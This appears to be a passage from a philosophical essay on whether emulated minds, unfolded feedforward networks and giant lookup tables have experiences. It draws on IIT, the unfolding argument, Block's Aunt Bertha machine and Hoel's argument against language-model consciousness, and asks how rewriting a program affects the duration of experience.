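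Computing can still be hard to separate from playback. Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, considers a grid of cells that signal to their neighbours with light. Normally each signal is four times as bright as the neighbours need. When a projector also shines on the grid, the cells emit half as much light and the projector supplies the rest. Either source would be enough by itself, and nobody can say which photons carried the signal. If the projector shows the same pattern that the cells are producing, the grid is computing its next state and playing it back at the same time. It would be odd to say that the mind has less experience because the projector supplies some of the light, since the cells still emit enough to produce every state.

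### Fixing part of the hour or part of the brain

These arguments are mostly about whether an experience occurs at all, but they can also imply that it gets shorter. Suppose rust has weakened only the chains along the second half of Olympia's row. If a machine counts as running the program only when it can handle every possible tape, the toothache never begins, because of chains the arm hasn't reached. If the machine only has to handle a surprise at the current step, the toothache stops halfway along the row. The arm makes the same movements in either case, so half of the toothache could disappear even though the machine performs just as many operations.

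The same problem would arise if the museum's visitors could talk to the emulation during the last 15 minutes of its hour. The engineers could then delete unused branches only from the first 45 minutes. If experience requires the ability to respond correctly to other inputs at every moment, the emulation's headache would last 15 minutes, but if experience depends on actual activity, it would last the full hour. The full hour is more plausible, since the emulation's neurons would affect one another in the same way throughout.

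If the engineers instead stored the first 45 minutes as constants, the program could load the emulation's state at the 45-minute mark and start computing from there. The emulation would remember an hour-long headache but would have lived through only the last 15 minutes of it that morning.

The engineers could also store constants for part of the brain and leave the rest running. Replacing the signals from the eyes with constants would do no more than Bishop's broken camera did. The engineers could then replace the activity of the visual areas, which they also know, and continue inward until no neuron depended on any other. If the visual areas stopped contributing to experience, the emulation might no longer see the room, but the neurons responsible for its pain could go on affecting one another for the whole hour, and its headache would last as long as before.

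## A looping network rebuilt without loops, and what tests could show

A recording can't respond to anything new, but engineers can drastically change a mind's internal structure and still keep all its responses. One much-discussed way is to remove the loops from a neural network.

In a recurrent network, some signals eventually return to the neurons that sent them. The brain has many such loops. In a feedforward network, signals pass from one layer to the next and never come back. For any recurrent network that runs in ticks, and any fixed number of ticks, engineers can build a feedforward network with the same outputs. They make a separate copy of all the neurons for each tick, and send any signal that would have gone back to an earlier neuron to that neuron's copy in the next layer. Researchers call this unfolding. The museum's engineers did something similar when they wrote out a separate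 copy of their program's loop for each minute, but unfolding deletes nothing.

### A loop of two cells

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a system with only two cells, x and y, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. On every tick the system receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and updates both cells together:

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The system's output is x.

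The loop works as a simple memory. Suppose both cells start at 0, and the input is 1 on the first tick and 0 after that. The 1 goes into y, then x, then back into y, so the output runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and keeps alternating. If a second 1 arrives while x is 1, the two cancel and both cells return to 0.

Unfolding ten ticks of this requires eleven x cells and eleven y cells, one pair for the start and one for each tick. The circuit writes to each cell only once. A third version is a table that stores the right output for every possible series of up to ten inputs, which takes 2,047 entries.

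| Version | Storage for ten ticks | XOR operations in ten ticks | What someone must do to hold y at 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 2 cells | 10 | Fix one cell |
| Unfolded chain | 22 cells | 10 | Fix eleven cells |
| Table | 2,047 entries | 0 | Nothing in the table corresponds to y |

Unfolding saves no operations here, and it needs eleven times as many cells. Unfolding an hour of an emulation's life would take more than 7.2 million copies of the brain. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, note that feedforward networks generally need many more neurons than recurrent ones, although image recognition is an exception. They think the brain is recurrent because it has to fit inside a skull. Someone who wanted to run a mind efficiently would usually add loops.

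The case is still useful because it changes a mind's structure without changing its function or, in this example, the amount of computation. If the unfolded mind experiences less than the original, that can't be because it performs fewer operations.

Unfolding can also make a real saving easier to find. In the two-cell system, the output after 1,000 ticks depends only on whether the total number of 1s that arrived on odd-numbered ticks is odd. A circuit that receives all 500 of those inputs at once can combine them in pairs and finish in nine rounds. But the saving comes from rearranging the calculation, as in the earlier cases of skipped moments, and it requires having all the inputs at the start.

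Kanai and Ma previously defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. By that definition, the loop, the chain and the table are equivalent. They now think a theory of consciousness must also consider what would happen if someone interfered with the system's internal parts. In the loop, one cell plays the role of y on every tick, so fixing that cell at 0 soon makes the output 0 for good, whereas no single cell has this role in the chain. Kanai and Ma conclude that the loop and the chain differ in internal structure, and that the table differs from both.

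The difference between the loop and the chain is smaller than this suggests. If someone sets y to 0 for one tick, both respond the same way, because the chain has a cell for y at that tick. They differ only in whether the same physical part serves as y from tick to tick. This is close to Shiller's worry about continuity, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting part matters for consciousness. The table departs more seriously from the loop, because it has no part that anyone could set to 0 to see what y does.

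### Why the chain has no experience according to IIT

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) start from features they think every experience has, then look for physical systems with matching features. One feature of experience is unity. Someone who wakes up and sees a white wall and a bed has one experience that includes both, not two separate experiences. IIT therefore requires a conscious system to affect itself as a whole, in a way that its parts taken separately don't.

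Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, measure integration by calculating how much of a system's power over itself would disappear if it were cut into parts in different ways. The cut that removes the least of this power, relative to the most it could have removed, determines the system's degree of integration. In a feedforward chain, later layers never affect earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only influence in that direction changes nothing. The chain's integration is therefore zero, and according to IIT it feels nothing as a whole.

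Under IIT, only the hardware counts, so the choice between loop and chain matters mainly for minds built from physical neurons or from chips wired like them.

Albantakis and colleagues also describe three small machines that differ from each other much less than a loop differs from a chain. Each could control a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each has three units that are either on or off, giving eight states, and every coin moves the machine to the next state in a cycle. The machines have the same outputs and, once we match up their states, the same cycle. They differ only in which units affect which.

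IIT measures the quantity of experience with a number called Φ, the sum of the cause-and-effect relations within a system. With one unit on and the other two off, the first machine has a Φ of 21.01, and the second has a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the machine splits into two smaller systems with very little Φ.

All three machines make the same number of state changes for the same coins, so according to IIT the quantity of experience can vary nearly sixfold with no change in the number of steps. Φ describes a system in its current state, so this isn't a difference in duration. An emulation rebuilt on the second plan instead of the first might have less experience at every moment of its headache and still have the headache for an hour. IIT even allows experience without any steps. Albantakis and colleagues think a system that has stopped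 changing might still experience something like "pure presence".

According to IIT, the museum's silent neurons also contribute to experience if they could have fired, and deleting them changes the experience even if no signal anywhere changes. Maudlin found this kind of result hard to believe. In a five-unit network studied by Albantakis and colleagues, Φ was 10.79 when a certain unit was on and somewhat higher when it was off. Φ fell to 3.31 when they fixed the unit so that it could never turn on.

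### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support any theory that ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another. Besides IIT, they discuss Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which says that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and that we see something consciously only when later areas send signals back.

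Their argument has four premises:

- Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rely on what people report.
- Every recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same outputs for the same inputs.
- No experiment can distinguish the two unless it looks inside them.
- Looking inside doesn't help, because we can't assume in advance which internal activity indicates consciousness. That is what the theory is supposed to explain.

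Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of her brain. She says she still enjoys the sound of rain. If scientists believe her, they must conclude that recurrence isn't necessary for hearing and that the theory is false. If they say she is wrong because her implant has no loops, they are relying on the theory they are trying to test.

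Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ as high as one likes without affecting behaviour, by inserting a highly integrated device into a feedforward network and then adding layers that undo its effect on the signal. With the right device, an engineer could in principle build a network that reports seeing a picture of a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the problem affects far more than theories about loops. A test compares the experience a theory predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience scientists infer from its reports. If the workings can vary while the reports stay fixed, then for any system the theory gets right, there could be another with the same reports but an incompatible predicted experience. Scientists would infer the same experience for both, so the theory must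 be wrong about one of them, unless the reports are misleading. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the workings can vary completely independently of the reports, and a theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, then either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong.

One theory, for example, holds that experienced duration is proportional to the number of operations. When a compiler simplified the neurons' arithmetic, this theory implied that the experience of an hour-long headache would shrink to 34 minutes, but both versions of the emulation report that it lasted an hour. If we trust such reports, the theory is false, and if we don't, the original's report was never evidence for it.

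Kleiner and Hoel argue that a theory cannot be tested if it makes experience depend only on what a mind can report. Such a theory avoids any mismatch between predictions and reports, but only because the reports determine the predictions, so no possible result could contradict it.

### Trusting people's reports and not the chain's

The last premise of the unfolding argument looks like the weakest. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later used them to correct those feelings. Scientists might similarly test a theory on awake and sleeping people, whose reports and circumstances they understand, and then apply it to a chain whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post, summarizes a published defence of IIT along these lines. The defenders think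 we can fairly use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing that person with an unfamiliar machine, and they say the unfolding argument assumes functionalism.

Kleiner and Hoel object to limiting the evidence to humans. If an animal acted as if it were in terrible pain while a theory predicted that it felt nothing, scientists who accepted this limit would have to ignore the animal. Kleiner and Hoel add that the problem may arise within human brains, because magnetic stimulation could alter internal activity without altering what the person says.

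Theories that fit all the human evidence can still disagree about the chain. Nobody has had their brain recompiled, so a theory that measures experience by operations and one that measures it by ticks could both predict everything we observe in people, yet give different answers for how long the emulation's headache lasts. Choosing between them would take some other consideration, such as simplicity.

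IIT's supporters derive the theory from features that each of us can find in our own experience, so they don't regard reports as its foundation. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT undermines this starting point. If experience can vary freely while reports stay the same, we can't trust reports about experience, including those on which IIT's axioms are based.

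An unfolded copy of an IIT theorist would write the same axioms and defend them just as confidently, even though, by its own theory, it would never have experienced anything. The real theorist can say that she knows her experience by having it, without consulting her own reports. That may be a good reason for her to believe that she is conscious, but it gives the rest of us a weaker reason to accept her theory, because she would write the same things if she were the unfolded copy.

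### The functionalist reply

Doerig and colleagues think their argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes. A feedforward network can do this too, by copying the information from layer to layer so that other parts can read it at any point.

In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2021) extends this defence to Kleiner and Hoel's more general argument. Changing a system's internal workings is a problem for a theory only if it changes the theory's predictions. Ganesh considers theories whose predictions depend only on functional states, which he defines by the outputs and further states that follow from each input. For example, the pattern 100 in a tollbooth circuit with feedback plays the same role as 111 in a circuit without it, so the two patterns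 count as the same functional state. Any replacement that preserves every response preserves these states, so the prediction stays the same.

Ganesh applies this to machines that take different numbers of steps. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, but it may need many more steps to reach the same answer. Ganesh's definition makes the two machines functionally the same. So if a theory of this kind is true, an emulation rewritten to use a tenth of the steps has the same experiences as before, and presumably the same amount of experience.

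The proof is sound but doesn't give us much reason to believe its conclusion. It shows that if a theory depends only on functional states, then changing something else can't contradict it. It doesn't show that steps or loops are irrelevant to experience. Ganesh says his theories can still fail tests, because several functional states may produce the same output, so a single report doesn't reveal which state a system is in. But if two systems would respond identically to everything, these theories must predict the same experience for both, and comparing their reports could never show that prediction to be wrong.

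The reply also doesn't protect organizational functionalism. Someone who thinks experience depends on how a mind's internal parts affect one another makes different predictions for systems that behave alike, so Kleiner and Hoel's problem applies to this view as well as to IIT. Hoel's later *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the argument to functionalist theories and language models.

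### Fading and dancing qualia

In defending organizational invariance, Chalmers tries to settle the matter by asking what it would be like to be partway through a replacement. Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.

Suppose a robot with the same organization as your brain has no experience. Surgeons could turn you into such a robot by replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Your experience might vanish all at once, but it is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could make that much difference. If it faded instead, at some stage you would look at a bright red apple and have only a faint pink experience, while sincerely insisting that it looked bright red. You would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet you would be wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing.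 Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that your experience wouldn't fade at all.

The second thought experiment concerns a robot whose experiences are merely different from yours, such as blue where yours are red. Somewhere in the series of replacements, there must be two stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install both versions of that tenth in one head, with a switch between them. Each time someone flipped the switch, your experience of an apple would change between red and blue, but you would never notice because your organization would stay the same. Chalmers calls these dancing qualia and thinks they are even harder to accept than fading qualia.

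In these arguments, only the material changes. Each chip does its neuron's job, and the parts still influence one another in the same way. Replacing the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant also changes the procedure, so Chalmers's principle doesn't cover it. But his thought experiment seems to work just as well. Surgeons could give the woman with the implant a switch that returned control to her own tissue. If flipping it made her experience of the rain's sound come and go, she would keep chatting about the rain without noticing. That is at least as hard to believe as someone not noticing an apple turn blue.

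So the dancing qualia argument may prove more than Chalmers wants, since he doubts that the right behaviour is enough for a mind. If the argument works for the implant, it should also work for a table that sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, and for the black boxes that gradually replaced an emulation in an earlier case.

The strongest objection to the argument is that there may be nobody left to notice a change. In the implant case, the rest of the woman's brain is unchanged, so she can still form beliefs and compare one moment with the next. As surgeons replace more of her brain, they eventually reach the parts she needs for this. If beliefs require a certain internal organization, the fully unfolded woman may have no beliefs about the rain, and there would be nobody to be mistaken. Neuron-sized chips don't raise this problem in the same way, because they preserve the organization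 that supports belief. The argument therefore gives good support for local changes of algorithm but much weaker support for rewriting a whole mind.

We can also apply it to duration. Suppose a compiler simplifies only the neurons that handle the right half of an emulation's vision, reducing their work from seven operations a tick to four. Two lights then come on together, one on each side, and go off together a second later. If each part of an experience lasted in proportion to the operations behind it, the left light would last nearly twice as long as the right one. Yet the emulation, watching both, would say they lasted equally long. People often misjudge how long an afternoon lasted, but it is much harder to believe that someone could miss such a large difference between two lights seen side by side.

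A defender of counting operations could say that a mind has a single duration, which depends on its total number of operations. Both lights would then last equally long. But this view is not much better, because simplifying the neurons that move the emulation's toes would make both lights briefer.

### When the mind says its day felt normal

Someone who has just paid for a rewrite will probably ask the emulation how it feels. If it says that its day felt as long as any other, that is reassuring, but it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether the day was shorter.

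An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. In terms of odds,

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the day was just as long ÷ chance of the report if it was shorter)

The engineers designed the rewritten program to give the same answers as the original. If they succeeded, the emulation would say that its day felt normal whether it lived through all of it, a tenth of it or none. The chance of getting that report is close to 1 whether or not the rewrite shortened the day, so the report should barely change the odds. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the rewrite had shortened the day should still think so.

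Human reports are more useful because nobody designed the thing we are testing to preserve them. When a patient wakes from a new anaesthetic and says that she felt nothing, her answer rules out some possibilities, because the drug could easily have led her to report something horrible. However, the drug might only have erased her memory. If engineers changed an emulation without trying to keep its answers the same, its report would similarly be some evidence that whatever normally produces such reports had survived.

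## The giant lookup table

If the aim is only to preserve a mind's answers, engineers could compute them all in advance and store them. The resulting machine would have no neurons, real or simulated, and would only look up each answer in a list.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine like this that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second party's remarks are sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might write the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

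When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a tidier version, the programmers choose one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on. The list becomes a branching tree, and the machine only has to track its position in the tree.

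Block thinks this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge from it how well he understands chess.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it processes information in such an elementary way, not because it echoes other people. If its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would echo nobody, and he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. He can't say exactly what richer processing would involve, but he doesn't think he needs to, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a complete theory of life.

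By intelligence, Block means having thought or reason. He adds in a footnote that the machine has no mental states, but his argument about intelligence doesn't show that it feels nothing. A newborn can't reason much, yet it can presumably feel pain. To conclude that the machine has no headache, we need a further premise, such as that pain also requires more than finding an entry in a list. This premise is plausible, because the machine handles "my head hurts" the same way as "what lovely weather", and nothing in it changes between replies.

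Input-output functionalists have to reject that premise. Block's idea applies to more than typing, because a robot with digital eyes and ears could receive only finitely many different inputs in an hour, and programmers could list a suitable movement for each series of them. If the robot would respond to everything just as a person would, an input-output functionalist has to conclude that it has the person's experiences.

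### Tables that could exist

With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is roughly what someone can type in five minutes. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. For an hour's test, Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 possibilities each. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but it still has 10^750 branches if the judge types half the sentences.

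Several computer scientists think these numbers matter. Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Levesque considers an easier task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need about 10^200 entries, which is too many for any real book. The book would have to contain a method of addition instead, and Levesque argues that someone who learned to follow it would know how to add. This is a good reason to think that a real system with complex behaviour must compute some of its responses rather than look them all up. It isn't a reason to think that the system feels anything, since a pocket calculator also computes sums rather than looking them up.

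In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculates the longest Turing test a lookup table could pass, given physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how fast information can travel. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds at most. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so short. If a single atom could store a whole reply, the universe would have enough atoms to cover every string of 55 characters, the length of "has your head been hurting since breakfast this morning", but not every string of 56. Shieber argues that a Turing test can therefore reveal the extra conditions that critics think intelligence requires, since anything that keeps up a sensible conversation for longer must be working out some of its replies.

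Scott Aaronson emphasizes that every extra remark in a conversation multiplies the table's size, whereas a person can keep talking with the same brain. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, he considers the view that the table has no mind because it is exponentially large, while a compact program that gives the same replies does have one. On this view, a program must be efficient to have a mind, and a compact rewrite of an emulation would meet that condition at least as well as the original. Aaronson finds the view interesting but declines to endorse it.

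Block had already discussed a similar condition, which Daniel Dennett suggested to him. He replies that anyone who adds it has conceded his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition might exclude us, since our brains may only postpone exponential growth in work.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that even the complete table might be intelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. A computer could turn this program into a table through a series of automatic transformations, as a compiler does. McDermott thinks the table would then be an optimized version of the program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan, because it would run out of replies after an hour. In his view, people dismiss the table because they focus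 on the trivial program that searches it instead of on the table as a whole. He concludes that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we would attribute to the original program.

But whether optimization preserves mental states is the question in dispute. Simplifying a neuron's arithmetic and replacing an hour of brain activity with a recording are both optimizations, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. A long series of transformations could include some that remove the experience, even if they all preserve the replies.

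Block answers the problem of size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. If input-output functionalism is a claim about what a mind is, it should apply to anything we can coherently describe, including things too big for our universe. A version like Pelczar's, in which laws of nature tie experience to inputs and outputs, is harder to refute this way, because a machine that can't exist in our universe isn't a counterexample to a law about what happens here.

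Block points out, though, that the laws preventing such a table are laws of physics, not laws about minds. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a skull. Pelczar could say that the table would have experiences in such a world, or that the laws connecting experience to behaviour would be different there. Neither answer is contradictory, but the first is hard to believe, as Block intended, and the second must explain why the size of the smallest particles should affect how experience is connected to behaviour.

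### A table small enough to build

Some complete tables could be built. Suppose an emulation with a headache sits in a bare simulated room for twenty minutes, after which the program stops. The only thing that varies is whether somebody knocks on the door at the start of each minute. The table needs an entry for each possible sequence of knocks and silences up to that point, which means 2 entries for the first minute, 4 for the second, and so on up to 1,048,576 for the twentieth, or 2,097,150 altogether. If each entry stores a recording of what the emulation says during that minute, the table would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

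An input-output functionalist could object that the emulation has abilities the disk lacks, since it could also have answered a question or noticed a smell. But the engineers could first disconnect every input except the knock. The disconnected inputs would be like the loose camera on Bishop's robot, which always supplied the same picture. It is hard to see why disconnecting them would cure a headache. The disk would then match everything the emulation could do in its twenty minutes, so input-output functionalists can't avoid the problem by saying that lookup tables are too big to exist. They have to either accept that a disk drive playing one of two million recordings has a headache or explain what else a mind needs.

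### Where the replies came from

To fill the table, the engineers could run the emulation's first minute twice, once with a knock and once without. They would save the state after each run, then run the second minute both ways from each saved state, and so on. This would take 2,097,150 minutes of simulated time, or about four years. Starting from the beginning for each series of knocks would take about forty years and produce an identical table. If running the emulation gives it a headache, filling the table would cause at least four years of headaches before anybody used it.

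Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that we should always ask where such a table came from. A table whose outputs describe an inner life just as a person's words would is extraordinarily improbable, so something must explain it. The obvious explanation is that somebody computed the entries from a description of a human brain. Doing this for all possible sensory inputs would mean creating an unimaginable number of people, some in extreme pain and most driven mad by inputs that made no sense. The table's outputs describe consciousness because those people were conscious. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce talk about consciousness because there is a person on the other end.

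Yudkowsky argues that the replies would still trace back to a conscious process even if the engineers had generated huge numbers of random tables and picked out one that talked like a person, because whatever recognized the right table was probably conscious. If someone picked the right table by pure chance, he thinks the table wouldn't be conscious.

This explains well why the table's replies sound conscious, but it doesn't show that the table itself feels anything. Suppose one disk holds results from four years of running the emulation, and another holds the same data by a fluke. Both would work the same way in use. It is hard to see how the first disk's history could give it a headache that the second lacks. On Yudkowsky's account, the headaches happened earlier, in the emulation.

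It's less clear whether every way of filling a table involves someone having the experiences. McDermott insists that his table doesn't require sentient beings to act out all the possible responses, because a computer can produce it by transforming a program. But the computer has to compute what the mind would say to each input, and that may require going through something like the mind's own states.

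The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work behind an object by its logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A row of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program can print it quickly. A list of a million random coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is the list itself, which a computer only has to copy.

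Block's table is probably very deep. It could be described fairly briefly, by giving the program for Aunt Bertha's mind and an instruction to run it on every possible conversation, but following that instruction would take an enormous amount of computing. Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. So if we found such a table on a distant planet, we would have strong evidence that a long computation had happened somewhere. This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's point.

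But logical depth doesn't tell us how much experience went into a table. A table of mathematical results could be deep without anyone having suffered to produce it. Depth also depends on the best short description of the table, not on how the table was actually made. A complete description of the emulation might take up more space than the disk with the recorded knocks. In that case, the shortest description of the disk's contents might be little more than a compressed copy of them, and the disk could be shallow even though the emulation had four years of headaches while filling it. If a rewritten emulation produced the same contents using a tenth of the operations, their depth would be the same.

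### Whether reading the table adds anything

Moravec's view that a complete table is as conscious as the program it replaces rests on an argument that Hal Finney set out in July 1999. We can turn a conscious program into a table by asking it every possible question and recording its answers. Moravec thought we could also work out the program from a complete table, because the table contains so much information. If each can be turned into the other, he suggested, they are essentially the same calculation, with most of the complexity in the program in one case and in the data in the other.

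Finney wasn't convinced. Some people keep secrets all their lives, and a program might also have thoughts that no conversation would ever bring out, in which case the table would contain no trace of them.

Moravec's view has a more basic problem, even if the program has no secrets. A table of the sums of the numbers up to n is the same whether its maker used a running total or a formula. Similarly, an emulation and its more efficient rewrite would produce identical tables. If the rewrite shortened an hour-long headache to six minutes, the table couldn't have the same experience as both. Moravec's view therefore works only if every program with the same replies has the same experience, which is what input-output functionalists already believe.

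Finney later gave a different argument for taking the table seriously. A table's index records the current position in the table, like the machine's place in Block's tree. Finney pointed out that the index carries as much information as a brain does, and that each change in it depends on the previous index and on what has just happened. He thought this made the changes as causal as those in a brain.

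Corbin (2001), in *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, tries to refute Finney's claim, starting with the mechanical arm that lays down Life boards. He thinks the arm only portrays the beings on the boards, the way a television re-creation portrays torture without hurting anyone. He thinks that if such a portrayal were enough for experience, we could find every possible experience in clouds of dust by interpreting them suitably, and nothing anyone did would matter. But he admits that he has considered only a single path through the table and hasn't yet refuted the claim about the complete table.

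In reply, Finney agreed that playback fails the usual condition about how a system would respond to inputs it never receives, but noted that a complete table meets it, because it has a reply to every input. He also said that the table represents the full complexity of the original program, which seems to concede too much. On Chalmers's account, a system must also have separate parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. The table's index is a single item, with no part that corresponds to a particular neuron.

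Corbin returned to the subject in 2008 with a table that stores states instead of replies. Given the complete state of a Life board or a brain, it looks up the complete next state. This table has a part for each neuron, so it is much closer to the original than Block's. Corbin worried that the address of each entry would resemble its contents too closely, since a few simple rules connect one state to the next. He therefore scrambled the addresses, so that working out the next state from an address would be far more complicated than applying those rules. He still thought that looking up the next state was fake computation and surely not conscious. He said that he had given up strict functionalism to avoid the conclusion about dust. That is a reason to want the table to be unconscious, but the scrambling isn't much evidence that it is.

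Finney also doubted that we can say where or when an experience takes place. If a computer is conscious, nobody can build a meter to find out whether the consciousness is in the processor, the memory or the power supply. If surgeons moved your brain to a distant vat and linked it to your body by radio, you would still feel as if you were inside your head. Finney suspected that an experience might have no definite time either. If so, there may be no answer to whether the headache occurs while engineers fill the table or while a visitor uses it.

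Even if this is true, some questions about duration could still be meaningful. An experience might last an hour even if we couldn't say when it happened. It would also matter whether using the table adds to the total amount of experience. If it does, each visitor to the room with the knocks adds twenty minutes of headache, and a thousand visitors add about two weeks. If it doesn't, the total stays at four years however many people visit. For a table of replies, it is more plausible that the total stays the same, because the emulation's neurons affected one another during those four years and nothing like that happens when the disk plays a recording.

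### From tables to language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel uses lookup tables to argue that today's language models aren't conscious. A lookup table has no changing internal state and no flow of information between parts, so a theory that implies it is conscious could only be based on its answers. Hoel dismisses any such theory as trivial because, as he argued with Kleiner, no evidence could contradict it.

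Hoel then connects the table to a language model. A network with one sufficiently wide layer between its input and its output can match the model's answers as closely as we like, and a table can match the network's. Suppose a theory implies that the language model is conscious because it has some feature the table lacks, such as many layers. Replacing the model with the table changes the theory's prediction but not the answers, so Hoel counts the theory as refuted. He considers a theory trivial if it implies that all three systems are conscious. Assuming that some informative theory of consciousness is true, he concludes that the model isn't conscious.

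The paper also applies this reasoning to programs. Every function a computer can carry out has a shortest program. If a theory distinguishes between an emulation and the shortest program that behaves the same way, Hoel thinks substituting one for the other refutes the theory. Otherwise, the details of the emulation's program make no difference to the theory, and it is trivial. The shortest program might be extremely slow, but the same dilemma arises for a faster one. If Hoel is right, a theory that says an efficient rewrite shortens experience is false, and one that says rewriting never matters is trivial.

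Hoel thinks this argument may not apply to humans, because we learn continually. A fixed table always gives the same answer to the same input, but a person who has just heard a question may answer it differently the second time. A language model seems to remember a conversation only because the software feeds it the whole conversation again with every new message. Hoel suggests that consciousness may require continual learning, and that every experience may have to leave a trace. An emulation that formed new memories would apparently meet this condition.

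But Block's tree seems to meet it too. The machine stores its position in the tree, so it can respond to a repeated question with "You've just asked me that". Hoel allows that a substitute for a human could learn through changes to its internal memory. If moving to a new branch counts as learning, a lookup table can learn, and theories based on learning face the same problem as the others. If it doesn't count, Hoel has to say which changes do. He mentions a possible kind of learning that doesn't involve reading and writing a separate memory, but requiring that kind would also exclude an emulation on an ordinary computer.

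In the blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta objects that a table would have to be physical to answer questions. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. A table of its outputs for every possible input would need 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, and covering every planet in the galaxy with data centres would fall short by a factor of about 10^9599. Nobody could ever observe this table's answers, so julianrdcosta argues that there is no evidence to hold fixed while swapping one system for the other. Anyone who sees a machine converse like a language model can infer that it has some complex internal structure.

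A commenter writing as the paper's author replies that a theory can fail even if the machine that would refute it is too expensive to build. If we could describe a machine that would contradict general relativity, physicists wouldn't ignore it just because of its size. The commenter adds that the lookup table is only one end of a chain of substitutes.

This reply is right that the shortest program is no bigger than the original model. But the table is useful to Hoel because it seems obviously mindless. We can't be nearly as confident that the shortest program that talks like a person is mindless, because it might do a great deal of internal processing. The blog post doesn't fully support its title, because a complex structure needn't be conscious.

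### An hour's talk in fifty lookups

Suppose, despite all this, that a table does have experiences while someone is using it. In Block's example, an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so the machine looks up about 50 replies. A livelier conversation might need a few hundred. If each lookup produced as much experience as one half-millisecond tick of an emulation, 300 lookups would produce 0.15 seconds of experience. Even if the table complained of a headache for the whole hour, it would feel less pain than a person feels in a single throb.

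But the number of steps depends on how the machine finds its replies. If it follows the tree, it takes one step to each new branch. If it searches an unsorted list of 10^1500 conversations, it has to compare the judge's first remark with each one. Counting each comparison as a tick would make that one reply last more than 10^1493 hours. By that count, sorting the list would make the machine's experience vastly shorter without changing a word it said.

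Clock time gives a more sensible figure, but the table can only match it by waiting. McDermott points out that a judge would get suspicious if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702, so the table has to store a time with each character. When the judge asks for the division, the machine finds the answer at once and then waits for as long as a real Aunt Bertha would spend dividing. If the table experiences the pause at all, it's hard to say what that experience could consist of, since nothing is happening except a countdown.

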